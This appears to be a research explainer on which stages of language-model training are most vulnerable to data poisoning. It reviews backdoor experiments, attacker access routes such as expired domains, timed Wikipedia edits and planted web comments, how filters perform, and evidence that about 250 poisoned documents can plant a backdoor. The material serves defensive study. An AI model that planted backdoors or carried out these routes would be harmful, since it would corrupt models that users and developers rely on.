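# Which stages of large language model training are most vulnerable to data poisoning, and how strong is the evidence?

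## What is data poisoning, and what would make one training stage more vulnerable than another?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters some of a machine-learning model's training data, or adds to it, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an obvious target because their developers train them on material that nobody fully controls, including public web pages, datasets that strangers have put online, and judgements from paid crowdworkers.

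Training happens in successive stages, each with its own kind of data. Someone who controls part of the data at any stage may be able to plant behaviour in the finished model. Knowing which stage makes this easiest would help developers decide where to focus their data checks, but the answer depends a good deal on what "easiest" means.

### The stages of training

Few developers publish a complete training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of every stage.

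Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model is given ordinary, unlabelled documents, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training favours whatever prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true. The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 percent and code from GitHub 6.9 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04 percent. A shorter phase called midtraining follows, with more weight on selected, higher-quality data. In Olmo 3 it uses 100 billion tokens.

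A model at this point can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which much of the literature calls instruction tuning, addresses this by training the model on example prompts, each paired with the response the developer wants. The smaller version of the Olmo 3 model that reasons step by step used about 2.27 million of these examples. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the objective as minimising −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to response *y* after prompt *x*. This quantity is zero when the model is certain of the example response and grows as that probability falls. Training therefore pushes the model to copy the example response, regardless of who wrote it.

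The next stage is training on preferences. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to score responses from these pairs. Its training minimises −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where *r* is the score, *x* the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred response, *y*⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model toward responses that score well. The training also penalises the language model for drifting far from the SFT model.

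Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the SFT model as the reference. Olmo 3's DPO stage used 200,000 pairs in which a strong model wrote the preferred responses and a weak model wrote the rejected ones, so no person ranked them.

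Many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program such as a unit test scores the model's output. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 prompts at this stage, and for some of them another language model scored the output instead.

Training datasets are much smaller in the last stage than in the first. Olmo 3 has about 1,700 pretraining documents for every SFT example. The proportions look similar in SmolLM3, another open model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens for everything after midtraining, a ratio of more than 200 to 1.

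Each stage's training objective matters to an attacker as much as its size. A poisoned SFT example contains the unwanted response itself, and training pushes the model to reproduce it. A poisoned preference pair in RLHF contributes only a false judgment about which response is better. That judgment must first corrupt the reward model, which can then reinforce only responses that the language model happens to write. DPO skips both steps by training the language model directly on the preference pairs.

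### Poisoning with and without a trigger

In a harmless invented example, an attacker wants an English-speaking assistant to answer in French whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker slips examples into the training data that pair the phrase with a French response. If this works, the model has a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue (the odd phrase) is called the *trigger*, and the behaviour it activates (answering in French) is the *payload*.

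Researchers run experiments similar to this one. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) used two kinds of poison, gibberish and language switching. For language switching, the planted responses were French translations of English documents. Other experiments use a payload with more obvious potential for harm, such as compliance with a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

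To test whether the invented attack worked, a tester could add the phrase to 200 new prompts. If the model answers 180 of them in French, the *attack success rate* is 90 percent. The tester should also run the same prompts without the phrase, because a model that answered every prompt in French would score 100 percent on the triggered prompts without having a backdoor. It would just have a fault that users would notice immediately. Sanderson and colleagues therefore measure the rate both with and without the trigger.

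Two further numbers describe how much poison the attacker used. If the attacker planted 100 examples in a dataset of 20,000, the *poison count* is 100 and the *poison rate* is 0.5 percent. The rate depends on which examples are counted in the total. In the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, the SFT data consist of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 show the model refusing a harmful request, and the poison rate is calculated as a share of those refusals alone. A rate of 2 percent is therefore 90 examples, or less than 0.4 percent of the whole dataset.

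Poisoned training data can plant a behaviour by describing it, without giving examples of it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which some of a model's training documents merely described a fictional assistant as one that answers in German. When asked to play that assistant, the model wrote in German.

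Poisoning also does not require a trigger. Suppose an attacker fills enough web pages with the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model trained on those pages repeats the claim to anyone who asks. Any tester who asks can catch the error, whereas ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor, because it affects only prompts that contain the trigger. Researchers can measure a backdoor's effect by comparing the same model's responses to prompts with and without the trigger, but for a planted falsehood the natural comparison is a second model trained without the poison.

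Some attacks fall in between. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, tested three attacks on instruction data. One made the model insert chosen content, or refuse too often, without any trigger. Another used literary quotations as explicit triggers. The third was triggered by the topic of the conversation, so a user could activate the payload without knowing it existed.

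The literature does not separate these cases consistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts any adversarial attack on the training or fine-tuning phase as poisoning, but describes the simplest form as one with a trigger. Anwar and colleagues define poisoning attacks as those that plant backdoors, which would exclude the Sydney case. The 2023 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists backdoor poisoning separately from three other kinds. Most experiments on language models use triggers, so most of what researchers know about the stages concerns backdoors and may not hold for planted falsehoods.

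### Four senses of "vulnerable"

A claim that one stage is more vulnerable than another can mean at least four things.

Calling a training stage more vulnerable can mean that an attacker needs less poison there. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls SFT "particularly vulnerable" in this sense, because its datasets are smaller and an attacker needs less data to influence the model. But comparisons between stages can differ greatly depending on whether poison is measured as a number of examples or as a share of the dataset. A poison rate of 0.1 percent in Olmo 3 would mean 3.87 million pretraining documents, about 2,300 SFT examples or 200 preference pairs. An attacker who needed that rate at every stage would have no realistic chance of poisoning pretraining, but the size of the dataset would not matter if the attack needed only a fixed number of documents.

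One training stage can be more vulnerable than another because outsiders can reach it more easily. The sources disagree about which stage that is. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as more accessible because anyone can put text on the web, while attacks on later stages assume access that an arbitrary web user lacks. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) likewise concludes that third parties can get poison into pretraining data at a practical scale. Yet *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* describes fine-tuning as "arguably more accessible". Both views could be right about different victims. A large laboratory may guard its fine-tuning data closely, while a small firm that adapts a model with a downloaded dataset does not.

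Calling a stage more vulnerable can mean that the effect of poisoning it lasts. *Persistence* is the usual word for how much of a planted behaviour remains after further clean training. An amount of poison that works at the end of one stage may have no effect by the end of training. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2 percent of the refusals in their SFT data and got an attack success rate above 90 percent, but the rate fell to near zero after PPO on clean preference data. However, Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training did little to remove most backdoors. Comparisons between stages are uneven because poison in the last stage doesn't have to persist through any later training.

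Vulnerability can also mean that the planted behaviour applies widely. A backdoor that changes the model's answers to one kind of question is a narrower problem than a *universal* backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request. This difference in breadth can reverse the effect of model size. Anwar and colleagues report that, at the instruction-tuning stage, Wan and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones to poison aimed at a particular task, but more robust to poison meant to plant a universal backdoor.

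These four may not agree. For example, the assistant that switches to French could have two attackers, one who poisons pretraining and one who poisons SFT. The figures are made up.

| Sense of "vulnerable" | Attack on pretraining | Attack on SFT | More vulnerable stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison needed | 1,000 web pages | 100 examples | SFT |
| Access for an outsider | Anyone with a website | Only the developer's contractors | Pretraining |
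| Attack success rate after later clean training | 20 percent | 70 percent | SFT |
| Breadth of the behaviour | Any prompt with the trigger | Only cooking questions with the trigger | Pretraining |

Pretraining and SFT are each more vulnerable on two counts, so which is more vulnerable overall depends on the attacker. Pretraining's openness to everyone matters little to a contractor who already has access to the SFT data. A stranger who only has a website can't take advantage of the fact that 100 SFT examples are enough.

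### The question as it stood in 2024

In a long survey of open problems in language model safety, Anwar and colleagues briefly ask which training stage is most vulnerable to poisoning, and what explains the differences between stages. They write that training has at least three distinct stages (pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF), and that poisoning is possible in principle at each because all three use partly untrusted data.

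The survey also reported that researchers at the time believed RLHF was "considerably more robust to poisoning attacks compared to instruction tuning". But a successful attack on RLHF was more worrying because it could produce a universal backdoor, which the survey said attacks on instruction tuning did not. Both beliefs rest on one experiment by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who also contributed to the survey.

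The survey calls for research on which stage is most vulnerable in terms of how much data an attack needs (amount) and how feasible the attack is in the real world (access). It separately raises the questions of whether a backdoor from an earlier stage reliably survives the later ones (persistence) and whether an attacker can plant a universal backdoor at any stage or only during RLHF (breadth).

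The 2024 belief about which stage was most vulnerable rested on a comparison of only two of the three stages, because there was almost no evidence on pretraining. Anwar and colleagues knew of no demonstration that an attacker could poison a language model's pretraining data by editing public web content, although a similar attack on vision models had needed a budget of only $60. They attributed this gap to the cost of experiments, estimating that training even the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $300,000. They suggested that researchers look for fine-tuning setups that could stand in for pretraining.

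The claim about breadth also looks weaker now than it did. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT attack made models comply with harmful questions held out of training when the trigger was present. This backdoor was at least broad, and it came from instruction data, before any preference training.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) complicates the case for RLHF's robustness. It reports that a backdoor attack on PPO-based training needs to poison at least 4 percent of the preference data, whereas an attack on DPO can succeed with as little as 0.5 percent. If that is right, the amount of poison that preference training can withstand depends heavily on the training algorithm.

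## Who can put data into each training stage, and what stands in the way?

In most poisoning experiments, researchers add the bad examples to the training data themselves, train the model and measure the result. This is a reasonable way to study the effects of poisoning, but it cannot show whether a real attacker could have inserted those examples.

Two groups have tried to measure how much access attackers have to pretraining data. Researchers have studied access to fine-tuning and preference data less, so claims about those stages are mostly inferred from who handles the data.

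### Buying web addresses that a dataset still lists

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to put chosen content into a large public dataset. One, split-view poisoning, exploits how publishers distribute large image datasets. For storage, privacy or copyright reasons, they often release only a list of web addresses with captions. Users then download each image from its original address, perhaps years after the publisher last checked it. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve any image they like to everyone who later downloads the dataset.

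At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset the researchers studied. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime. The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

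The researchers tested whether such small amounts matter by training an image model on a local copy of another dataset, LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The trained model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of the ten targets.

But the $60 price doesn't apply to language models, because Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute saved copies of their pages. Someone who buys an expired domain can't change the copies developers already have, and can only post new text for the next crawl to collect.

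Checking cryptographic hashes can also completely prevent split-view poisoning. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. If the publisher records a hash for every image, the downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. This also discards a lot of harmless data, though. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Many of the online images that didn't match had probably just been resized or re-encoded. Six datasets now publish hashes, but LAION-400M's maintainers made checking them optional.

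The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this describes "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". The reply seems fair, since three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

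The other attack, frontrunning, does apply to text. Developers who want Wikipedia in their training data usually download one of the snapshots its operator makes twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but reverting an edit doesn't remove it from a snapshot that already exists. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied can edit it just before then.

Carlini and colleagues found that the copying followed a regular order, so they could predict to within about 30 minutes when most articles would be copied. They then used 18 months of edit history to estimate how long bad edits last, and found that about 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining these results, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. This is a share of articles, not tokens, and an article counts as poisoned however little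 of it the attacker changed.

Nobody tested this on the live site, because the researchers thought making the edits would be unethical. Their estimate also leaves out rate limits and bans, which would surely stop someone who tried to edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. The figure is therefore more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could take over.

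Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's pretraining data. That fraction could still be enough for an attack if only a few hundred poisoned documents are needed, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found for a simple backdoor.

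Of the 35 non-English editions in the analysis, 22 appeared easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was that 8.2 percent of an edition's documents could be poisoned, and the highest was 25.3 percent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

To prevent this, Wikimedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. On the English edition, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. The estimates describe snapshots from 2022 and would be out of date if the copying process has changed since then.

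### Leaving comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a small target with a lot of people watching it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considers a much larger one, the comment sections under ordinary web pages. Its contribution is to follow a planted comment through the whole process that turns web pages into training data. It writes the chance of success as a product:

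P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment remains in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous step. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced the real comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, the open data collection used for Olmo 3.

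| Step | Share of remaining pages that pass | Share of all scanned pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9 percent | 2.4 percent |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8 percent | 0.70 percent |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4 percent | 0.28 percent |
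| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1 percent | 0.13 percent |

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference, probably because it compared whole documents. A hundred different articles still count as different documents when the same comment appears under each one.

At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, a number that automated tools could easily post.

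The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites. On other people's sites, they detected comment systems but didn't test whether the sites would accept a stranger's comment. In a larger count, at most 23 percent of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account, and spam filters and moderators would remove some of the comments posted there. The sample also included only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, but an attacker can't be sure that the crawler will visit a chosen page. These limits suggest that 0.13 percent is too high for a real attack on Dolma 3. Other developers' filters could be stricter or looser.

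Using the same method, the researchers also ruled out poisoning through adverts, which let advertisers place their own content on other people's pages. They found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages. Advertising networks load their content separately, after the page itself, and Common Crawl doesn't save it.

They also tested whether such comments affect a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short passages praising one company over a rival. When these passages made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the difference shrank, with rates of 54.0 and 51.3 percent. An opinion planted in the training data may therefore not be noticeable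 to users of the finished assistant.

### What filtering and source checks can catch

The filters in the table of steps removed about 95 percent of the poisoned pages that reached them, but this doesn't show that they are good at catching poison. They also removed most of the same pages with their original comments. The pass rate was 7.2 percent for the originals and 5.5 percent for the poisoned versions, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters judge the quality of whole documents, and one bad comment barely changes the quality of a long page.

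Open developers publish these filters, so an attacker can practise against them, but this may not help much. When the researchers had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds and told it which ones had got through, the comments did not become significantly more likely to pass.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, and this has a larger effect. In a test on four kinds of poison, gibberish payloads survived rephrasing in 1.2 percent of documents and the trigger in a set of harmful exchanges survived in 6.7 percent, but plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent. Rephrasing is therefore a much better defence against backdoors that use odd strings than against planted falsehoods.

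A backdoor can also use normal text as its trigger instead of an odd string. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested triggers made of ordinary-looking file paths, in documents that stated the rule linking trigger to payload. These documents read like normal technical writing, so a filter that looks for strange text or chat transcripts would find little to flag. A filter would also need to catch nearly all of the poison, because a small amount can be enough.

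Developers can instead judge a text by its source rather than its content. They can give trusted sources more weight than anonymous ones, strip out comments before training, or compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Carlini and colleagues are less hopeful about doing this across the whole web, because there is no trusted original to compare pages with, and they think any list of trustworthy domains will be "ad-hoc at best". They suggest that developers could accept only what appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites.

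Source weighting can increase a model's exposure to poisoned text. If a developer repeats Wikipedia several times in the training data because it is reliable, any bad edit in the snapshot is repeated too.

### Reaching fine-tuning and preference data

Far fewer people can add to a laboratory's fine-tuning data than to the web, but each of them may supply a much larger share of the dataset.

Contractors are the clearest example of outsiders who can put data into fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied". A contractor who wrote 500 examples for a dataset of 25,000 would supply 2 percent of it, a share that nobody could expect to reach in a pretraining corpus by posting comments.

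These datasets are also easier to check because they are small. Suppose 100 of 20,000 examples are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random should come across about five of them. By contrast, a team that read 10,000 random documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mix would have less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. The reviewer also has to recognise the poison. A French answer to an English question is easy to spot, but a reviewer may miss a slightly biased product recommendation.

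Developers can protect preference data by asking several people to judge the same pair of responses and keeping the majority view. With three annotators per pair, one attacker can't outvote two honest people who agree, but honest people often disagree, and then the attacker has the deciding vote. If, hypothetically, the two honest annotators agreed on 70 percent of pairs, the attacker would decide the other 30 percent. Majority voting also doesn't help when only one person rates each pair or when several annotators collude. It doesn't apply to SFT examples that one person writes alone, or to preference pairs like Olmo 3's that no person ranked.

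Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad. If the developer uses these ratings in preference training, anyone with an account can contribute data. An attacker who does this has less control than a contractor, because users write the prompts and rate the answers, but the model writes the answers. A developer can limit each account's influence or compare users' ratings with those of trusted annotators.

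Smaller developers often start from datasets that strangers have published, so an attacker could release a useful dataset that contains some poisoned examples. Checking the file's hash is little help, because it only confirms that the file is the one the publisher released, and the publisher may be the attacker. Even a laboratory that produces its own data may accidentally include content written by strangers, for example if it records an AI agent browsing live websites and trains another model on the recordings.

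Fine-tuning services let customers upload examples and receive a customised version of a company's model. The customer controls all the fine-tuning data, so access is no obstacle to poisoning. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their backdoor experiments this way, using OpenAI's public service for GPT-3.5-turbo. But poisoned data affects only that customer's version of the model. The people at risk are those who use that version without knowing how its owner trained it, or a customer whose own data came from a poisoned source.

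A downloaded checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of a trained model, requires the most trust. Whoever trained it controlled every stage up to that point, and whoever hosts it may be able to replace it. Cybernews' *Microsoft AI research team allegedly leaks 38TB of private data* describes an example from 2023, in which a link Microsoft's researchers had published to some open models accidentally let outsiders overwrite everything in the same storage account. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, warned that an attacker could have put malicious code into all the models stored there. That would have been file tampering rather than data poisoning, but anyone who downloaded the models would have been just as exposed.

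Microsoft returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The summary describes what such attacks can do but names no victim, so it supports the claim that the route is technically possible but isn't evidence that criminals have used it.

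### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The article presents the damage as a possibility, so it is evidence that people intend to poison models, and perhaps that some have tried, but not that they have affected any deployed model.

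The campaign may not achieve much. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great deal of random noise in their training data, but a tiny amount of carefully designed poison can cause a specific error. Thousands of protesters posting different kinds of nonsense would mostly add noise, and quality filters are designed to remove such text. A smaller group that agreed on one false claim and repeated it in fluent prose would be more concerning.

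The same researchers looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison image datasets. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. The only match in one dataset was a domain owned by a speculator showing adverts. They also examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

On this evidence, nobody has shown that an outsider changed a deployed language model by poisoning its training data. Users would probably notice if poisoning made a popular chatbot much worse, but they would be unlikely to notice a backdoor, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. A successful backdoor attack could therefore have happened without leaving any public evidence.

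### Is private data safer?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes post-training data (everything used after pretraining) as "usually privately curated and safe" to explain why its experiment poisons only pretraining data. No measurement supports the claim, but it is plausible. A laboratory that pays for its own examples knows who wrote them, can read a good sample and can stop working with a supplier it distrusts, none of which is possible with billions of web pages.

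There are reasons for concern about these datasets, since they are small, developers outsource much of the work, and researchers have hardly studied the checks, but these reasons don't establish that the data are unsafe. Souly and colleagues say only that an attacker could potentially infiltrate contractors, and they don't estimate how often one would succeed.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the attacker is specified, since private curation keeps most outsiders out. Its effectiveness against insiders is much harder to judge. A laboratory could measure this by asking a few trusted contractors to submit harmless marked examples and counting how many reach the final dataset, which would give fine-tuning an equivalent of the 0.13 percent figure.

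| Stage | Who can reach it | Likely scale | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, ordinary web pages | Anyone who can post online | About 0.13 percent of attempted pages reach the data, probably fewer in practice | Quality filters and source weighting |
| Pretraining, Wikipedia | Anyone who can edit an article | About 6.5 percent of well-timed edits, before bans and rate limits | Reversions by volunteers, delayed snapshots |
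| Supervised fine-tuning | Contractors, publishers of public datasets, customers of fine-tuning services | Possibly hundreds of examples from one person, but unmeasured | Reading samples and knowing the supplier |
| Preference training | Annotators, and users if the developer trains on their ratings | One person's share of the ratings, but unmeasured | Agreement between annotators |
| Any stage before a model's release, for those who download it | Whoever trained or hosts the checkpoint | Up to all of the training data | Trust in the publisher, hashes against later tampering |

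## How many poisoned documents does pretraining take?

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that 100 were too few. The number needed didn't grow with the amount of training data. This was surprising because earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the data, which would be impractically large for a large model.

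### Why researchers thought in percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. But they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their experiment could not show whether a larger dataset needs more poison. In practice, developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla scaling, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

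The table shows how quickly the number of poisoned documents needed to make up a fixed percentage of a dataset grows with the dataset's size. It assumes each poisoned document is 1,680 tokens long, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens at 20 per parameter | Documents needed to poison 0.1 percent of tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
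|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035 percent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 0.001 percent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 0.0003 percent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016 percent |

If an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, the largest models are easier to poison, because their training data draws on more pages where someone could plant a document. The size of that data would protect them if the attacker instead had to poison a fixed percentage of it.

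### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. To vary the amount of data while keeping the model the same, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The eight resulting combinations of model and dataset used between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

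Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then the payload, a run of random tokens. Gibberish is a fairly mild payload, but researchers can measure its effect at any point during pretraining. They can't do that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text even without the backdoor.

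The measure was perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token *xᵢ*. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. The researchers took 300 passages from outside the training data, let each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly fallen apart.

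With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

Three poison counts are too few to show that the required number is exactly constant. It could be 110 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, and the results would look the same. But the results do rule out a fixed percentage of the training data. In the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, 100 poisoned documents were too few. If the required number grew in proportion to the data, the largest dataset would have needed more than 4,300, but 250 were enough.

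*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* used a target of 250 documents to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on. But its comments were only a few dozen words long, whereas the documents used by Souly and colleagues were much longer and consisted mostly of gibberish, so 250 short comments might not have the same effect as 250 whole documents.

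### Changing the rate, the density and the timing

Training dozens of models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from many points in its training. The researchers could load a checkpoint and resume pretraining with poisoned data added. This time the poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German, a more selective change than producing gibberish because the model has to keep writing sensible text.

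The researchers first compared runs over 300 training steps in which 0.1 to 5 percent of samples were poisoned. Runs with very different poison rates reached similar attack success rates once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned samples. Runs with lower poison rates took longer to reach that number. All the runs used the same model, so differences in model size can't explain the result.

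The attack required more poisoned documents when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each gradient step, a single adjustment to its parameters based on the whole group. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 stretches of text. The researchers filled 10, 25 or 50 percent of a poisoned batch with poison, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect.

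Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. For example, 1,024 poisoned samples are spread over two batches at a density of 50 percent, but about ten batches at 10 percent, so the model takes about five times as many steps on the same amount of poison. They leave this hypothesis for others to test properly.

In a realistic attack, poisoned documents are scattered at random, so the number of poisoned documents would be almost the same as the number of training steps that contain one. Even the smallest model's standard dataset would make more than 5,000 batches of Pythia's size, so 250 poisoned documents would nearly all land in different batches. Results from the 72 models therefore can't show which of the two numbers matters.

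Last, the researchers varied when in training the model saw the poison. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's 143,000-batch pretraining run, and trained each on up to ten batches that contained only poison. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for all three. Every checkpoint reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, even though the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, which are higher early in training, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

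Souly and colleagues also used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe the Pythia results, and it found

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^*β*),

where *β* is the amount of poison. The formula makes sense if *β* counts fully poisoned batches. It then gives a success rate of 14 percent after one batch, 48 percent after two, 76 percent after three and 90 percent after four. The amount of clean data does not appear in it at all. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or the search could produce a different formula, so this is best read as a description of one curve.

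The poisoned models otherwise behaved almost normally. They switched language only in response to a trigger or, sometimes, a similar-looking phrase. On eight standard benchmarks, one poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean model.

### Why doesn't clean data dilute the poison?

Souly and colleagues suggest that two opposing effects explain their result. Larger models train on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, as earlier work on language model scaling had found. If these effects roughly cancel out, a 13-billion-parameter model needs about as many poisoned documents as a 600-million-parameter one.

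This is plausible, but their own results suggest there may be little dilution to cancel. When they kept model size fixed and changed the amount of clean data, the attack worked about equally well. This was true of the small models trained on half or double the usual data, and of Pythia at every poison rate. They add a similar condition, writing that larger models may be easier to poison "provided there is at least a small dampening" from the extra clean data.

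A simpler possible explanation, which these experiments don't test, is that the trigger in a typical backdoor appears almost nowhere in the clean documents. Those documents therefore don't contradict the planted rule, and adding more of them shouldn't make the model unlearn it. If this is right, the number of poisoned documents required should stay roughly constant for backdoors with rare triggers, but it could grow with the dataset when ordinary text teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker wants.

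On this account, if clean data does not dilute the poison and larger models do learn from fewer examples, then larger models should need fewer poisoned documents. They may well need fewer, but an experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss the difference.

### Larger models and harder payloads

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times as large as that dataset. If 250 documents of the same length could still plant a backdoor in a model trained on that mix, they would make up about 0.000007 percent of the tokens, but this extrapolates far beyond the scale tested. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, whereas these experiments went no higher than 40.

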